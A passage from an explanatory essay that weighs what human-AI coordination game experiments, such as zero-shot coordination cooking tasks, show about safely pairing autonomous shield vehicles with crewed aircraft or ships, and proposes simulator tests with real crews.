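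The games also remove several of the hardest parts of the problem. The machine can see the whole kitchen, and nobody is trying to deceive or destroy the team. In the experiment by Sheng and Paleja, the game did not advance until every player had chosen a move, so a slow decision had no penalty. The human partner also never loses consciousness or turns sharply to escape a missile, as a pilot might.

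Average scores are also a problem, because a lost soup lowers the score by 20 points, while a collision at sea may kill people. Suppose a machine makes a disastrous guess in 1% of games. If 73 people each play with it once, as in the largest of these studies, there is a 48% chance that none of them will see one. A machine could therefore have the best average score and still be unsafe to put beside a crewed vehicle.

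In one respect, the games are harder than real operations, because zero-shot coordination assumes that the partners have never met. A real crew can train with its escort for weeks, agree on signals and learn its habits. An armed force or road authority can also write procedures that limit the number of conventions. A short briefing beforehand might have prevented some of the failures in these experiments.

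The experiments strongly support the warning that success with simulated partners does not guarantee success with people. That warning applies directly to *BodyGuards* and to the simulations in which software controls both the aircraft and its defender. The experiments are much weaker evidence that any particular training method would make a shield vehicle safe.

A sensible next step would be to test real crews in a driving or flight simulator. The researchers could give some crews a way to announce their plans, have the machine guess the plans of the others, and then change the mission halfway through. Besides the average result, they should record how often the machine was confident but wrong, how long it left its partner unprotected while it waited, and whether the crews changed how they drove or flew because of the machine.
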